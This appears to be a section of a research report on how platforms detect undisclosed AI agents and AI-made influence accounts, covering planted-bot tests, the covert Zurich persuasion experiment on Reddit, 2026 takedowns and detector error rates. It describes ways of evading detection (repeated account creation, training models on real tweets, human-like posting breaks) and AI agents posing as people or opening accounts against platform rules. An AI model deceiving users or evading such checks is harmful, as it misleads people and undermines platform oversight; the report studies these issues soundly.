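| Instagram | Three accounts suspended as fake; the fourth remained |
| Threads | Access lost with each suspended Instagram account; the fourth remained after phone verification |

Radivojevic and colleagues conclude that every platform failed to detect and prevent the bots. That is too harsh on Meta, since Facebook and Instagram each caught three accounts out of four. The researchers suspect that frequent logins during testing, and perhaps empty profiles, gave those accounts away. If so, Meta responded to signs of automation, as it would need to do to find undisclosed AI agents.

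The researchers still got an account through, because nothing stopped them from opening a fourth. If a platform catches each new account with probability *q*, independently of earlier attempts, an operator needs 1/(1 − *q*) attempts on average to get one through. That is four attempts at 75%, as in this test, and 20 at 95%. Twenty attempts would be a nuisance for a hobbyist but hardly an obstacle for a government. A platform that recognises returning operators would do better.

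One surviving account is weak evidence about a single platform. Even if X caught nine out of ten such accounts, a single test account would have a one in ten chance of surviving. Researchers would have to plant 29 accounts and see none suspended to be 95% confident that a platform catches fewer than a tenth of them. The results for X, LinkedIn, Mastodon and TikTok are stronger evidence when taken together. If each platform caught half of such accounts, the chance that all four would miss theirs would be only one in 16.

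The Mastodon result is the most relevant to disclosure rules, because the missing label broke the rules of the server the researchers used. But the account had published only one word, and there was no victim or complaint, so it would have been surprising if anybody had noticed. For ethical and legal reasons, the researchers couldn't let the bots talk to other users, and they acknowledge that this kept them from testing whether interaction makes detection more likely.

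The test also predates much of the enforcement described earlier, including X's liveness checks and its removal of 42,000 chatbot accounts, so the results don't necessarily describe the platforms today.

### Larger tests with agents that didn't post

Some later researchers have planted many more accounts, though their aim was to study recommendation algorithms. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents on X for 24 days from election day in November 2024. Each agent had an invented age, home and political outlook. The agents never posted, but a language model decided whether they should like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

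The researchers planned to use 1,120 accounts but could deploy only 826 because the rest failed verification at creation. X's registration checks may therefore have stopped about a quarter of the accounts before they did anything. The deployed agents were active for a median of 12 days. Only 2.3% were active for three days or fewer, and only 9.7% lasted at least 21 days.

Temporary locks by X, as well as suspensions, reduced the number of days an account was active, so that number doesn't show how long X took to suspend an account. The researchers don't say how many accounts X suspended. They also tried to avoid detection, so a careless operator would probably have lost accounts sooner.

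The results on TikTok were more favourable to the people running the accounts. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), TikTok banned one planted account after its first day and no others. This is consistent with the 4% that TikTok removed in the NATO StratCom experiment, although the accounts were quite different.

The agents on X should have been easier to find than "Laura Bennett" in one respect, because hundreds of them shared an operator and only 14 personalities. But they also left almost no public trace, which should have made them harder to find. Together they made about 14,000 likes and 13 follows, and they wrote nothing that other users could doubt. The test is therefore useful evidence of how well X detects automation, but it can't show how long an agent would last if it argued with people who could report it.

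### Undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview

Researchers from the University of Zurich let AI accounts argue with people on r/changemyview without telling them the accounts were AI. In this Reddit community of almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A user who finds a reply persuasive can award its author a "delta". The community doesn't allow undisclosed AI-generated comments.

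Between November 2024 and March 2025 the accounts replied to 1,061 posts, according to the researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Language models wrote the replies, in some cases after another model had guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. A researcher reviewed each comment for harmful content before it appeared. Some replies used invented identities, including a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, 404 Media reported in *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

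The accounts made 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. In the researchers' analysis, the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. They used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now far behind the best available.

Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts (62%) without help from the researchers who ran them, according to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, which adds that the order of events is somewhat unclear. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* attributes the removals to automated spam filters. Reddit hasn't explained why it missed the other 13.

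The rest came to light because the researchers wrote to the community's moderators in March 2025, after the experiment, and listed the accounts that Reddit had removed and those still active. The moderators complained to the university and waited for its answer before telling their users in late April. In their announcement, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), they named the 13 active accounts and said they had not yet asked Reddit to remove them.

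Reddit then banned all the accounts and prepared formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said neither the company nor the moderators had known about the experiment beforehand, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter scrutiny of such studies. Its ethics commission initially defended publication because the project yielded "important insights", but the researchers abandoned the study after the public reaction.

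Removing 21 of the 34 accounts is a respectable result for Reddit, especially since they averaged only about 52 comments each over four months. But there is no sign that Reddit removed any of them for failing to disclose AI. If spam filters caught them, Reddit may not have known that a language model was writing the comments. Reddit also did not trace the other 13 accounts from the 21 it removed, although all 34 had the same operator and argued in the same community.

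Users did no better. The researchers say that nobody in the community ever raised the concern that AI might have written any of the 1,783 comments. The community's rules may partly explain this. In their announcement, the moderators reassured users that Rule 3 didn't prevent them from discussing the fake accounts there, so some users may have had suspicions that they didn't feel free to express in public.

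Of all these tests, this one used accounts that behaved most like "Laura Bennett". They answered strangers on contentious subjects, under ordinary usernames, at a modest pace. The main difference is that humans reviewed the replies and may have caught some of the odd or repetitive ones that would have exposed an unsupervised agent. The consequences, however, depended entirely on the researchers' honesty. Reddit could threaten legal action because it knew whom to contact, and the university could issue a warning because the investigator worked there.

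### AI colleagues on LinkedIn

In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff ran an informal test with agents that had more freedom. He founded a company, HurumoAI, in which every other founder and employee was an AI agent. When he asked the agents to create LinkedIn profiles, they did so themselves, he explained in Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*. LinkedIn doesn't allow bots, and it soon banned every agent except the chief executive, "Kyle".

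Kyle posted advice about running a start-up and gained more than 300 connections. Ratliff thinks most, but not all, of them knew Kyle was an AI. LinkedIn's marketing department knew, because it invited Ratliff and Kyle to give a video talk to more than 500 employees. LinkedIn banned Kyle the next day.

This is one journalist's account of a handful of agents, and it doesn't explain how LinkedIn found the ones it banned quickly. They belonged to one small company, so LinkedIn may have connected them. Kyle behaved well, posted about ordinary subjects and stayed on the network while LinkedIn was banning other agents from the company. The timing of Kyle's ban suggests that LinkedIn acted because its staff had met the agent, not because its software had detected it.

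Disclosing that Kyle was an AI might not have kept the account up. LinkedIn removed at least two accounts created for AI "co-workers" whose profile pictures marked them as open to work, according to GigaLaw's *LinkedIn removes accounts for dedicated AI agents*. A spokesperson said that creating a fake account violates LinkedIn's terms of service. When a platform bans AI agents altogether, labels mainly help it find them, so operators who want to keep their accounts have a good reason not to label them. Operators are more likely to follow a disclosure rule on platforms that allow labelled agents.

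## Takedowns of AI-made political accounts

Platforms removed several groups of AI-made political accounts in 2026, many of them in the run-up to the US midterm elections on 3 November. The relevance of these cases to disclosure rules depends on why the platforms acted.

### Pro-Trump avatars

In January the New York Times began tracking TikTok posts in which AI-generated people praised Donald Trump. It found at least 304 accounts sharing them, according to the article The Star carried as *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media*. In separate videos with the same ungrammatical caption, a blonde at a racetrack, a brunette at a stadium and a redhead at a basketball court each told viewers that if they supported Trump, they had just made a friend. The accounts the Times reviewed did not disclose that these people were AI-generated.

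Several of the accounts had more than 35,000 followers, and some posts had more than 500,000 views. Trump reposted content from one account. Its avatar had a heavy foreign accent in her first two posts and an American accent the next day. Researchers told the Times that many commenters seemed to think the avatars were real people.

TikTok reviewed the 304 accounts and reported "zero indication of covert influence operations". It concluded that the owners were spammers seeking engagement and said it was removing the accounts. The repeated captions and shared avatars fit that explanation, but they would also fit a hired political campaign. Experts the Times consulted couldn't tell which explanation was correct. The Times reported no evidence from TikTok that would let anyone check the company's conclusion.

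TikTok could also have objected to the missing labels under its rule on realistic AI video. It may have found spam a more convenient ground because spam justifies removing a whole account, whereas the labelling rule concerns individual videos.

The Times and the researchers it consulted found about twenty similar accounts elsewhere. YouTube said it was terminating channels that broke its policies on spam and deceptive practices. Only Meta mentioned disclosure in its response, saying that users had to disclose photorealistic AI content or face penalties, but that such content could be hard to identify. The Times didn't report that Meta had penalised anyone.

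Nobody can calculate how long the TikTok accounts lasted. The first visible video on nearly all of them was less than a year old, but owners can delete older videos, and the Times couldn't establish when the accounts were created. Some had disappeared by the time the Times published its article.

The owner of a suspended account would mainly lose its followers, because the content would be cheap to replace. The co-founder of Doublespeed, a company that runs synthetic influencers from racks of smartphones, estimated that each post cost between $1 and $3. One account posted 37 videos after early February, so at that rate its entire output would have cost between $37 and $111.

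Instagram suspended a much larger account, which showed an AI-generated female soldier posing beside Trump. The Star's *Fervent and fake* (2026) reports that the account had nearly a million followers by then, but gives no reason for the suspension. Daniel Schiff, who studies AI governance at Purdue University, said many such influencers used politics "as a means rather than an end". One of them sent followers to a website that sold pro-Trump artwork for up to $500. The owner of an account like that could add an AI label and keep selling, so a disclosure rule suits these accounts better than it suits covert propaganda accounts.

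### Channels that had labels

YouTube removed many channels from a group whose videos mostly carried AI labels. In *Pundit by Prompt*, Sadek and Turner (2026) described more than 300 accounts and channels they had found for Graphika, a company that tracks online networks. More than 150 used a recurring cast of invented commentators to discuss world affairs, gold and silver. More than 140 were YouTube channels with deepfakes of real people, such as the broadcaster Rachel Maddow.

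Most of the YouTube videos had a label saying the content was altered or synthetic, but Sadek and Turner saw no such labels on the other platforms. By 21 July, when they published their findings, more than 200 of the YouTube channels were no longer available. The reasons they could find included breaches of Google's or YouTube's terms of service and YouTube's community guidelines.

Those reasons are too general to show what each channel did wrong. A fake Rachel Maddow might break a rule against impersonation whether or not the video has a label. Still, the labels didn't protect the channels as a group. They didn't always deter viewers either, since some left comments and questions for the presenters.

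Sadek and Turner couldn't identify the operators or confirm that the channels belonged to one network, although the repeated faces and video templates suggest shared production. They also suspected that some channels existed to make money. Most channels dated from 2026, but a few went back to 2007. Several had deleted their old videos and started again with a different subject or persona, so a channel's age doesn't reliably show how long its AI commentators had been on YouTube.

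### Networks on Facebook and Instagram

Meta cited coordinated inauthentic behaviour as its ground for taking down every influence network counted in its August report, including the 35 Iran-linked accounts that posed as Americans. Meta found those accounts through an internal investigation. The operators had connected only through proxy or hosting services in the United States and Canada, which hid their location. They also messaged politicians and news outlets to propose collaborations, but none of these approaches succeeded, a Meta spokesperson told Axios. Meta described the campaign's reach as "moderate".

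Meta removed the accounts for using false identities, and it would have had the same reason to do so if the operators had drawn every meme by hand instead of making some with AI. An AI label on each meme would not have made the accounts legitimate, because the supposed students and graphic designers would still have been fictitious.

Meta didn't disclose when the 35 accounts opened or when it removed them. Its report mainly covers action taken in the first half of 2026. In its previous report, Meta gave more detail about a network of about 300 Iran-linked accounts and pages. That operation reached Facebook and Instagram in the summer of 2025, and Meta disrupted it late that year, according to The Record, so it lasted between three and six months on Meta's services. The operators had been active on X since 2024.

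A commercial operation in Israel was much larger. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 1,044 Instagram accounts and four Pages, and concluded that the operators probably worked for several clients. They posed as local news outlets, religious organisations and activists in countries including France, Togo and Australia. To make the main accounts' posts look popular, they used automated fake accounts to post relevant AI-written comments under them. The operators called this "Mother-Child". They also aimed a small cluster of the automated accounts at the mayoral campaign in New York.

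Meta gives account numbers for twelve influence networks in the report. Together they had about 1,700 Facebook and Instagram accounts, and the Israeli operation had nearly three-quarters of them. The typical network was much smaller. One Russian operation invented a think tank, the "International Burke Institute", and staffed it with AI-generated analysts who had profile photographs, biographies and videos of them speaking to the camera. The operation had 15 accounts and nine Pages, which only about 200 accounts followed. Meta found it after a tip from OpenAI.

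### X's announcements

X announced far more accounts than Meta did, but gave less detail. On 27 August it said it had identified a bot farm of about 200,000 "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts", according to the statement quoted in Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*. Of these, 200 (0.1%) had posted about AI and energy policy, and X didn't explain what the rest had been doing.

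It isn't certain that X removed all the accounts. TechRadar reported that X had suspended accounts that violated its Authenticity policy, but the sentence it quoted, that X does "suspend accounts that violate our Authenticity policy", describes only a general practice. Axios reported in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) that it was unclear what action X would take, and X didn't respond to its questions. Renée DiResta, who used to analyse takedowns at Stanford's Internet Observatory, wrote in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that X had only vaguely implied a takedown.

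AI probably helped to produce the posts about data centres. In June OpenAI banned the users behind what looks like part of the same network. They had asked ChatGPT for short comments and images that blamed data centres for higher electricity costs. AI therefore made this material at a person's request, but it's unclear whether people or software then posted it. DiResta points out that nearly three months passed between OpenAI's report and X's announcement. That gap doesn't show how long X took to suspend the accounts, because X didn't disclose when it first noticed them or when it acted.

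On 14 October X said it had suspended 13,000 accounts linked to Iran, China and Russia. Sunil (2026), in *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*, reported that the accounts had posted and amplified content about candidates "across the political spectrum". X found them through its own sweeps and investigations, under its rules against spam and coordinated inauthentic behaviour. It gave no breakdown by country. Sunil doesn't report how many of the accounts used AI or over what period X suspended them.

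Outside researchers gave better dates for one operation that month. *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), by the online threat investigation company Alethea, describes a new wave of Doppelganger, the Russian campaign that Meta has also been fighting. Alethea found more than 50 fake personas that posed as Israelis or French voters. The operators created them on 6 and 7 September, left them alone for a month, then had each one post once between 7 and 9 October. One batch of posts shared an AI-generated image of a Democratic donkey tearing an Israeli flag.

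More than 1,000 other accounts quoted these posts in replies to politicians, news outlets and sports accounts. All of those that Alethea sampled were created within eight and a half hours on 5 October. Together, the 1,000-plus accounts produced an estimated 150,000 quote-posts in three days. Only about 38,000 were still visible on 10 October, because X had suspended the accounts behind the rest, roughly three-quarters of the total, within three days of the posting.

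That was fast compared with the other 2026 cases, but these accounts were also easy to recognise. Nearly all had the default profile picture, a name that followed the same formula, and the same posting schedule. The quote-posts had no text of their own, so a simple script could have produced them. Alethea counted surviving posts rather than surviving accounts, and X gave no public reason for the suspensions. Some of the accounts may be among the 13,000 that X announced four days later.

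On 30 October, four days before the vote, Graphika reported that Spamouflage, a long-running campaign linked to China, was still active on X. ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026) says that one account seemed to have replaced another that was no longer on the platform. The replacement had apparently attacked Democratic leaders during the government shutdown of October 2025, which would mean it had survived for about a year. The article doesn't mention any use of AI.

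Graphika also flagged four accounts that had begun amplifying pro-Trump personas. Another flagged account, with more than 200,000 followers, presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture but posted pro-China content and divisive material about the United States. Graphika couldn't determine whether someone had hijacked the account or its owner had sold it. Darren Linvill of Clemson University saw "no chance" that the campaign would sway any real political debate.

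### Moldova

It is unclear whether TikTok removed any accounts or videos in a campaign to incite protests in Moldova. *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova*, by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, describes at least 25 accounts that began the campaign in late February. They spread AI-generated videos of angry crowds and urged people to join a protest on 25 March. Most used nearly the same profile picture, based on the Moldovan coat of arms. DFRLab found that the accounts had posted against the EU before the campaign.

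After police and journalists exposed some of the accounts, a number of posts disappeared, but accounts in the network were still active on 25 March, when no protest took place. The DFRLab couldn't tell whether TikTok had removed the posts or the operators had deleted or hidden them. TikTok could have acted because most of the protest videos had no AI label, or because the accounts were coordinated.

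Removing the fake accounts would have left most of the audience in place. Three local influencers who took part together had about 23.6 million likes, comments and other engagements, compared with about 26.3 million that the DFRLab counted for all the accounts it analysed. Those totals include videos unrelated to the protest. The influencers appear to be real people with their own followers, and an AI disclosure rule could at most have required them to label the videos.

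### What the platforms left out

The table lists the known timing and grounds of each case. "Not given" means neither the platform nor the researchers supplied the information.

| Case | Accounts | First known activity | Found by | Removed | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Trump avatars, TikTok | 304 | Mostly within the previous year | The New York Times | Under way when TikTok replied | Spam |
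| AI soldier, Instagram | 1 | Not given | Not given | By 11 May | Not given |
| Protest videos, Moldova, TikTok | At least 25 | Late February for this campaign | Police, journalists and researchers | Some posts gone by 2 April | Unknown |
| AI commentators and deepfakes, YouTube | Over 200 channels removed | Mostly 2026 | Researchers | By 21 July | Terms of service or community guidelines |
| Iran-linked accounts, Meta | 35 | Not given | Meta | Probably first half of 2026 | Coordinated inauthentic behaviour |
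| Israeli operation, Meta | 1,259 | Not given | Meta | Probably first half of 2026 | Coordinated inauthentic behaviour |
| Chinese bot farm, X | About 200,000 | Not given | X | Unclear | Authenticity policy |
| Doppelganger, X | Over 1,000 | 7 October | Researchers, and apparently X | Many by 10 October | Not given |
| Iran, China and Russia, X | 13,000 | Not given | X | Announced 14 October | Spam and coordinated inauthentic behaviour |
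| Spamouflage, X | At least 5 | Possibly October 2025 | Researchers | No removal reported | None |

Only the Doppelganger case has dates precise enough to measure time to suspension in days, and those dates came from Alethea. X gave no start dates when it announced its two largest cases, so readers can't tell from the announcements whether X caught the operations within a week or after three years.

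The announcements also omit how many suspect accounts each platform examined and how many it cleared. X's 13,000 suspensions could represent nearly all of the foreign political accounts on its service or a small fraction of them. TikTok's review started from a newspaper's list, so its result doesn't indicate how many similar accounts TikTok would have found by itself.

### Removal for a missing label

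In these cases, no platform said it removed an account for lacking an AI label. The missing label could have played a part where the reason is unknown, as with the AI soldier on Instagram, but there is no evidence that it did.

This is weaker evidence of neglect than it may seem. Platforms rarely announce that they have labelled a video or reduced an account's reach, the usual penalties for failing to disclose AI, so a platform could enforce its labelling rule thousands of times without adding a case to the table. Meta's stricter penalties also came too late to affect most of the removals in its report.

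The accounts also gave platforms easier grounds for removal than undisclosed AI use. They shared captions, faces, creation dates or owners, and many pretended to be particular kinds of people. Testing a disclosure rule on its own would require an account such as "Laura Bennett", which belongs to no network and breaks no other rule. None of the 2026 cases involves such an account, though a platform that removed one would have little reason to publicise it.

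### Agents and personas

In 2026, at least 450 accounts featured invented, AI-generated people, counting the 304 TikTok accounts and the 150 or more that Graphika linked to recurring personas. This total excludes the deepfake channels because they imitated real people, such as Rachel Maddow.

It is much harder to establish how many of the 450 accounts had people posting. Neither the Times nor Graphika could identify the operators. Companies such as Doublespeed can run many avatars from one office, so software may have published a large share of the videos. Meta's cases are a little clearer, since it attributes the fake analysts at the Burke Institute to "individuals behind this network", which suggests that people managed them using AI as a tool.

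The accounts most likely to have been AI agents are the automated commenters in the Israeli operation. An AI wrote comments to suit each post, and software published them in large numbers. But the operators had apparently chosen in advance which posts most of these accounts would comment on, so the accounts had less freedom than an agent that chooses its own targets. Meta doesn't say how many of the network's 1,259 accounts were commenters, so the network could have included several hundred probable agents or more than a thousand.

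The 35 Iran-linked accounts would also count if US officials were right that AI agents generated them. X's announcements add no further cases. A "bot farm" of 200,000 accounts implies automation, but ordinary scripts can run one without AI.

### Evidence that AI hasn't multiplied the accounts

Despite X's large totals, Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* did not find that AI has let foreign governments flood the platform. The company trained machine-learning models to identify inauthentic accounts on X that shared pro-Russia or pro-China content, and compared 2024, 2025 and 2026. The number of active accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, while the number of posts fell by half.

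The content changed more than the number of accounts. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russia accounts and doubled among pro-China ones. Pro-Russia accounts used a median of six languages, up from two in 2024, probably with the help of AI translation. Both groups posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russia accounts stopped posting for a long stretch each day, similar to a human sleep pattern.

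Two Six Technologies concludes that the operators aren't widely using AI agents to create accounts. It suggests that they may lack the skills or that X's defences may be stopping them. Instead, they have been reusing old accounts for new tasks. During Armenia's elections, a 2024 account that claimed to be American shared a video smearing the country's prime minister. The Philippine culture blog that Graphika flagged fits the same pattern if its new posts come from a new owner.

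On average, 86% of the accounts the models flagged were inauthentic by the company's definition, and the models caught 83% of the accounts that met it. If they flagged 10,000 accounts, about 1,400 would be mistakes and they would have missed about 1,760 others, errors too small to hide a tenfold increase.

The method could still miss growth in other kinds of accounts, because it excludes disposable accounts that push a single narrative and accounts that discuss another country's politics without ever mentioning Russia, Ukraine or China. It would probably miss many of Doppelganger's October accounts, as well as a Chinese account that posted only about American electricity bills. This may explain why X reported a farm of 200,000 accounts when Two Six Technologies counted no more than 11,000 for China.

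A steady number of active accounts doesn't rule out faster creation. The total stays the same whether operators open and X suspends 1,000 accounts a month or 10,000. An operator can also hand an old account to an AI agent, as IntelEye did with the accounts it bought. A slower pace and a nightly break could indicate either a person or a well-instructed agent.

The findings are more convincing about which accounts have influence. The typical account received one like, share or other engagement for every three to 50 posts. But each year the company found about 15 pro-Russia accounts with tens of thousands of followers, which averaged 17 to 22 engagements per post. These accounts also wrote much of the original material that the rest of the network shared. Some of their engagement came from other fake accounts, but suspending those 15 would probably still hurt the network more than suspending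 thousands of the others.

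## Mistaken suspensions and accounts shared by humans and AI

A platform can suspend undisclosed AI agents sooner by acting on weaker evidence or judging accounts after fewer posts, but either way it will suspend more accounts by mistake. If agents are a small minority of accounts, even a low error rate among the rest means many mistaken suspensions.

Suppose a network has 100 million accounts and 1% of them, or one million, are undisclosed AI agents. If a detector catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts, it flags 900,000 accounts correctly and 990,000 wrongly. Fewer than half of its flags are correct, even though it classifies almost 99% of all accounts correctly.

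The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate, which is the share of the other accounts that the detector wrongly flags.

| False-positive rate | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 900,000 | 4,950,000 | 15% |
| 1% | 900,000 | 990,000 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 900,000 | 99,000 | 90% |
| 0.01% | 900,000 | 9,900 | 99% |

The table's figures are too favorable because a platform usually lowers the false-positive rate by requiring stronger evidence, and so misses more agents. If the detector caught only half of the agents at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 83% of its flags would be correct, but 500,000 agents would stay active.

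A second check on the flagged accounts can help more. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first check's, 810,000 agents and only 9,900 other accounts will fail both. In practice the mistakes tend to overlap, because someone who posts dozens of short, similar replies a day may look automated to any detector.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives a general formula for the share of flags that are correct: π*h* / (π*h* + (1 − π)*f*), where π is the share of accounts that are agents, *h* is the share of agents caught and *f* is the false-positive rate. A detector can therefore do well in a test with many bots and badly on a real network with few. In *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*, 93% of the flags from the best detector without text signals were correct, but 43% of the accounts in the sample were bots. The detector's results imply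 a false-positive rate of about 5%. If only 1% of accounts were bots, about 15% of its flags would be correct.

In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) found evidence that a platform can identify bots more reliably if it waits for an account to post more. They trained detectors on AI-written imitations of real Reddit and Telegram users, then tested them on Twitter accounts. Given one post by a bot and one by a person, one of the detectors rated the bot's post as more likely to be AI-written 72% of the time. With 20 posts from each account, it rated the bot as more likely to be AI about 97% of the time.

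Even the 97% result would leave many people wrongly flagged. If the scores of bots and people follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 90% of the bots would wrongly flag about 68% of people after one post and 8% after 20. "Laura Bennett", at forty replies a day, would write 20 posts in half a day, but an agent that posts three times a day would take a week. The bots in the test were also easy to spot, because researchers had originally found them through posts in which they revealed themselves.

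### Tests of bot detectors

The published accuracy of bot detectors varies widely with the dataset used to test them. The detector described in *CSC* (Qian, Zhao and Niu, 2026) uses an account's text, profile, behaviour and connections. It correctly classified 86.7% of accounts in TwiBot-20, a standard collection of labelled Twitter accounts, but only 72.5% in the larger TwiBot-22. Its scores on TwiBot-22 imply about 27 mistakes for every 20 bots caught, counting both missed bots and false positives.

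The labels are uncertain too. According to *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025), TwiBot-22's labels came from a mixture of hand-written rules and older classifiers. A new detector can therefore score lower for correctly classifying accounts that the older classifiers got wrong. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that many benchmarks are also too easy, because they pick genuine users at random. It recommends testing detectors on people who post as often as bots but show no sign of coordination, since detectors can easily mistake them for bots.

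*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a five-day experiment in which the researchers knew which accounts were bots. On a purpose-built network, 80 bots trained to evade detection mixed with human participants. Only 35% to 56% of the flags from ready-made detectors were right. One detector flagged every account and was right 51% of the time, so about half of the accounts in that comparison must have been bots. The detector with the most reliable flags caught 60% of the bots, but the results imply that it also flagged nearly half of the people. If bots made up 1% of accounts, only about one in 80 of its flags would be right.

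Retraining the detectors on accounts from the same campaign helped considerably, but a platform can do that only after it has identified some of the bots. The participants' reports were more reliable than the ready-made detectors. Of the accounts they jointly identified as bots, 67% were bots, but they missed nearly half of the bots. The researchers also gave more weight to participants who had proved accurate, which a platform could do only by auditing its users' reports.

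Bot detectors wrongly flagged people long before language models. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) describes a 2017 study whose detector wrongly flagged 15% of people and missed 11% of bots. In the 100-million-account example, about 6% of that detector's flags would be correct. According to *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022), the public bot-scoring service Botometer once classed 47% of members of the US Congress as bots. The figure later fell to 0.4%, but by then the tool's training data included such accounts as examples of humans, so the drop is little evidence that the tool had become fairer to people outside Congress.

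*Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study, used Botometer to check for bots in a sample that included prolific sharers of fake news. It examined all 272 accounts that scored above 0.4, a common threshold, and identified only 11 suspected bots. Even if it missed another 125 bots among these accounts, half of the flags would still be wrong.

### AI text in short posts

Detecting AI authorship is especially difficult on social networks because posts are short. Many detectors score each token (a word or part of a word) by how predictable it is and average the scores. An average over ten tokens varies much more than one over 200, so more short posts by humans cross the threshold for being classified as AI by chance.

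Janga and Zhan (2026) calculate in *How Short Is Too Short?* that a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of 200-token human passages should wrongly flag about 12% of 50-token ones, if the average human score doesn't change with length. Binoculars, one of the detectors they tested, fits that assumption fairly well, and with a threshold set on 200-token passages it wrongly flagged 29% of ten-token ones. For two other detectors, human scores fell as passages got shorter, so the same kind of threshold produced fewer false positives on short text but caught little of the AI writing.

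A separate threshold for each passage length kept the average false-positive rate at 5%. At that rate, Binoculars caught 59% of 200-token AI passages but only 10.5% of 10-token ones. If a platform judged each of the 100 million accounts on one 10-token post, about 2% of its flags would be correct. False-positive rates also varied with the type of writing. At 50 tokens, another detector with a single threshold wrongly flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news passages. Janga and Zhan recommend against making decisions about individuals based on a short-text detector alone.

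Some commercial detectors don't accept texts below a minimum length. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) gives the minimum as 250 characters for GPTZero, 350 characters for Copyleaks and 80 words for QuillBot. A standard post on X has at most 280 characters.

Specialised training helps detectors, but the benefit may not carry over to new bots. The best detector that Trokhymovych and colleagues trained ranked AI posts above human ones 97% of the time on their own data, but 71% of the time on posts from real bots. They also found text from a larger model harder to detect than text from a smaller one. An operator can make detection harder still by training a model on real tweets. *When Detection Fails* (2025) found that this cut a detector's accuracy by nearly 30 percentage points and made the model's tweets harder for people to identify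 as AI-written.

### Accounts run partly by people

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text couldn't identify AI agents, because a person may have chosen, edited or approved the text. Researchers call accounts that mix human and automated behaviour "cyborgs". *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) notes that these accounts blur the distinction between bots and real users. They also make it unclear what counts as a false positive.

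Suppose a councillor has a chatbot draft her posts, then edits and publishes them. Flagging her account would be a mistake under a rule about AI agents, because she decides what appears, but it could be correct under a rule that required labels on all AI-written text. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) deals with a milder case, treating human writing that a model has lightly polished as human and a flag on it as an error. A platform sees only the councillor's finished post, not the drafts and edits that could show how much she contributed.

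An agent that waits for approval is a harder case. The European guidelines exempt text that a human properly reviews and sends, so the duty to disclose an interaction effectively begins when approval becomes a formality. Suppose an employee approves all forty of "Laura Bennett's" daily replies. At 30 seconds per exchange, reading them all would take 20 minutes. If the approval log shows that he finished in one minute, he spent an average of 1.5 seconds on each and can't have reviewed them properly. A record of thousands of approvals with no changes or rejections would also be suspicious. But the campaign group or its software supplier would hold these records, and a dishonest operator could falsify them.

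A scheduled feed creates the opposite problem. A shopkeeper might write a week's posts on Sunday and have software publish one every morning at nine. No AI is involved, but the timing would be the same if an AI had written the posts. Drafts or the AI developer's records could distinguish the two cases. If the software also began sending customers AI-written replies that nobody reviewed, the European rule would require disclosure for those replies but not for the shopkeeper's own posts. Labeling each AI reply would describe such an account more accurately than labeling the whole account.

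### Finding the humans on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a network where only AI agents could post, so the usual problem was reversed, and the accounts that misled people about who was posting were the ones with humans behind them. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to identify these accounts by the timing of their posts. The software behind most agents activates them at regular intervals of four hours or more, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any time.

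Li measured how irregularly an agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4.5, 4 and 5.5 hours give about 0.14, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 16 hours, which have the same average, give about 1.5. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and 29.9% fell in between. The other agents, 82% of the total, had posted too little to classify. Observation time also affected the results, because some agents that looked regular over ten days looked irregular over fourteen.

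Nobody knew which agents were autonomous, so Li used a 44-hour shutdown to validate the method. Afterwards, operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours and concludes that human-influenced agents returned first. But Li also attributes a high share of regular accounts over the following days to autonomous agents resuming before human operators did. Both figures can be right because they cover different periods, but the explanations conflict, so the shutdown is weak support for the method. Timing also can't be used to tell whether a person intervened to deceive, to test an agent or to make a joke.

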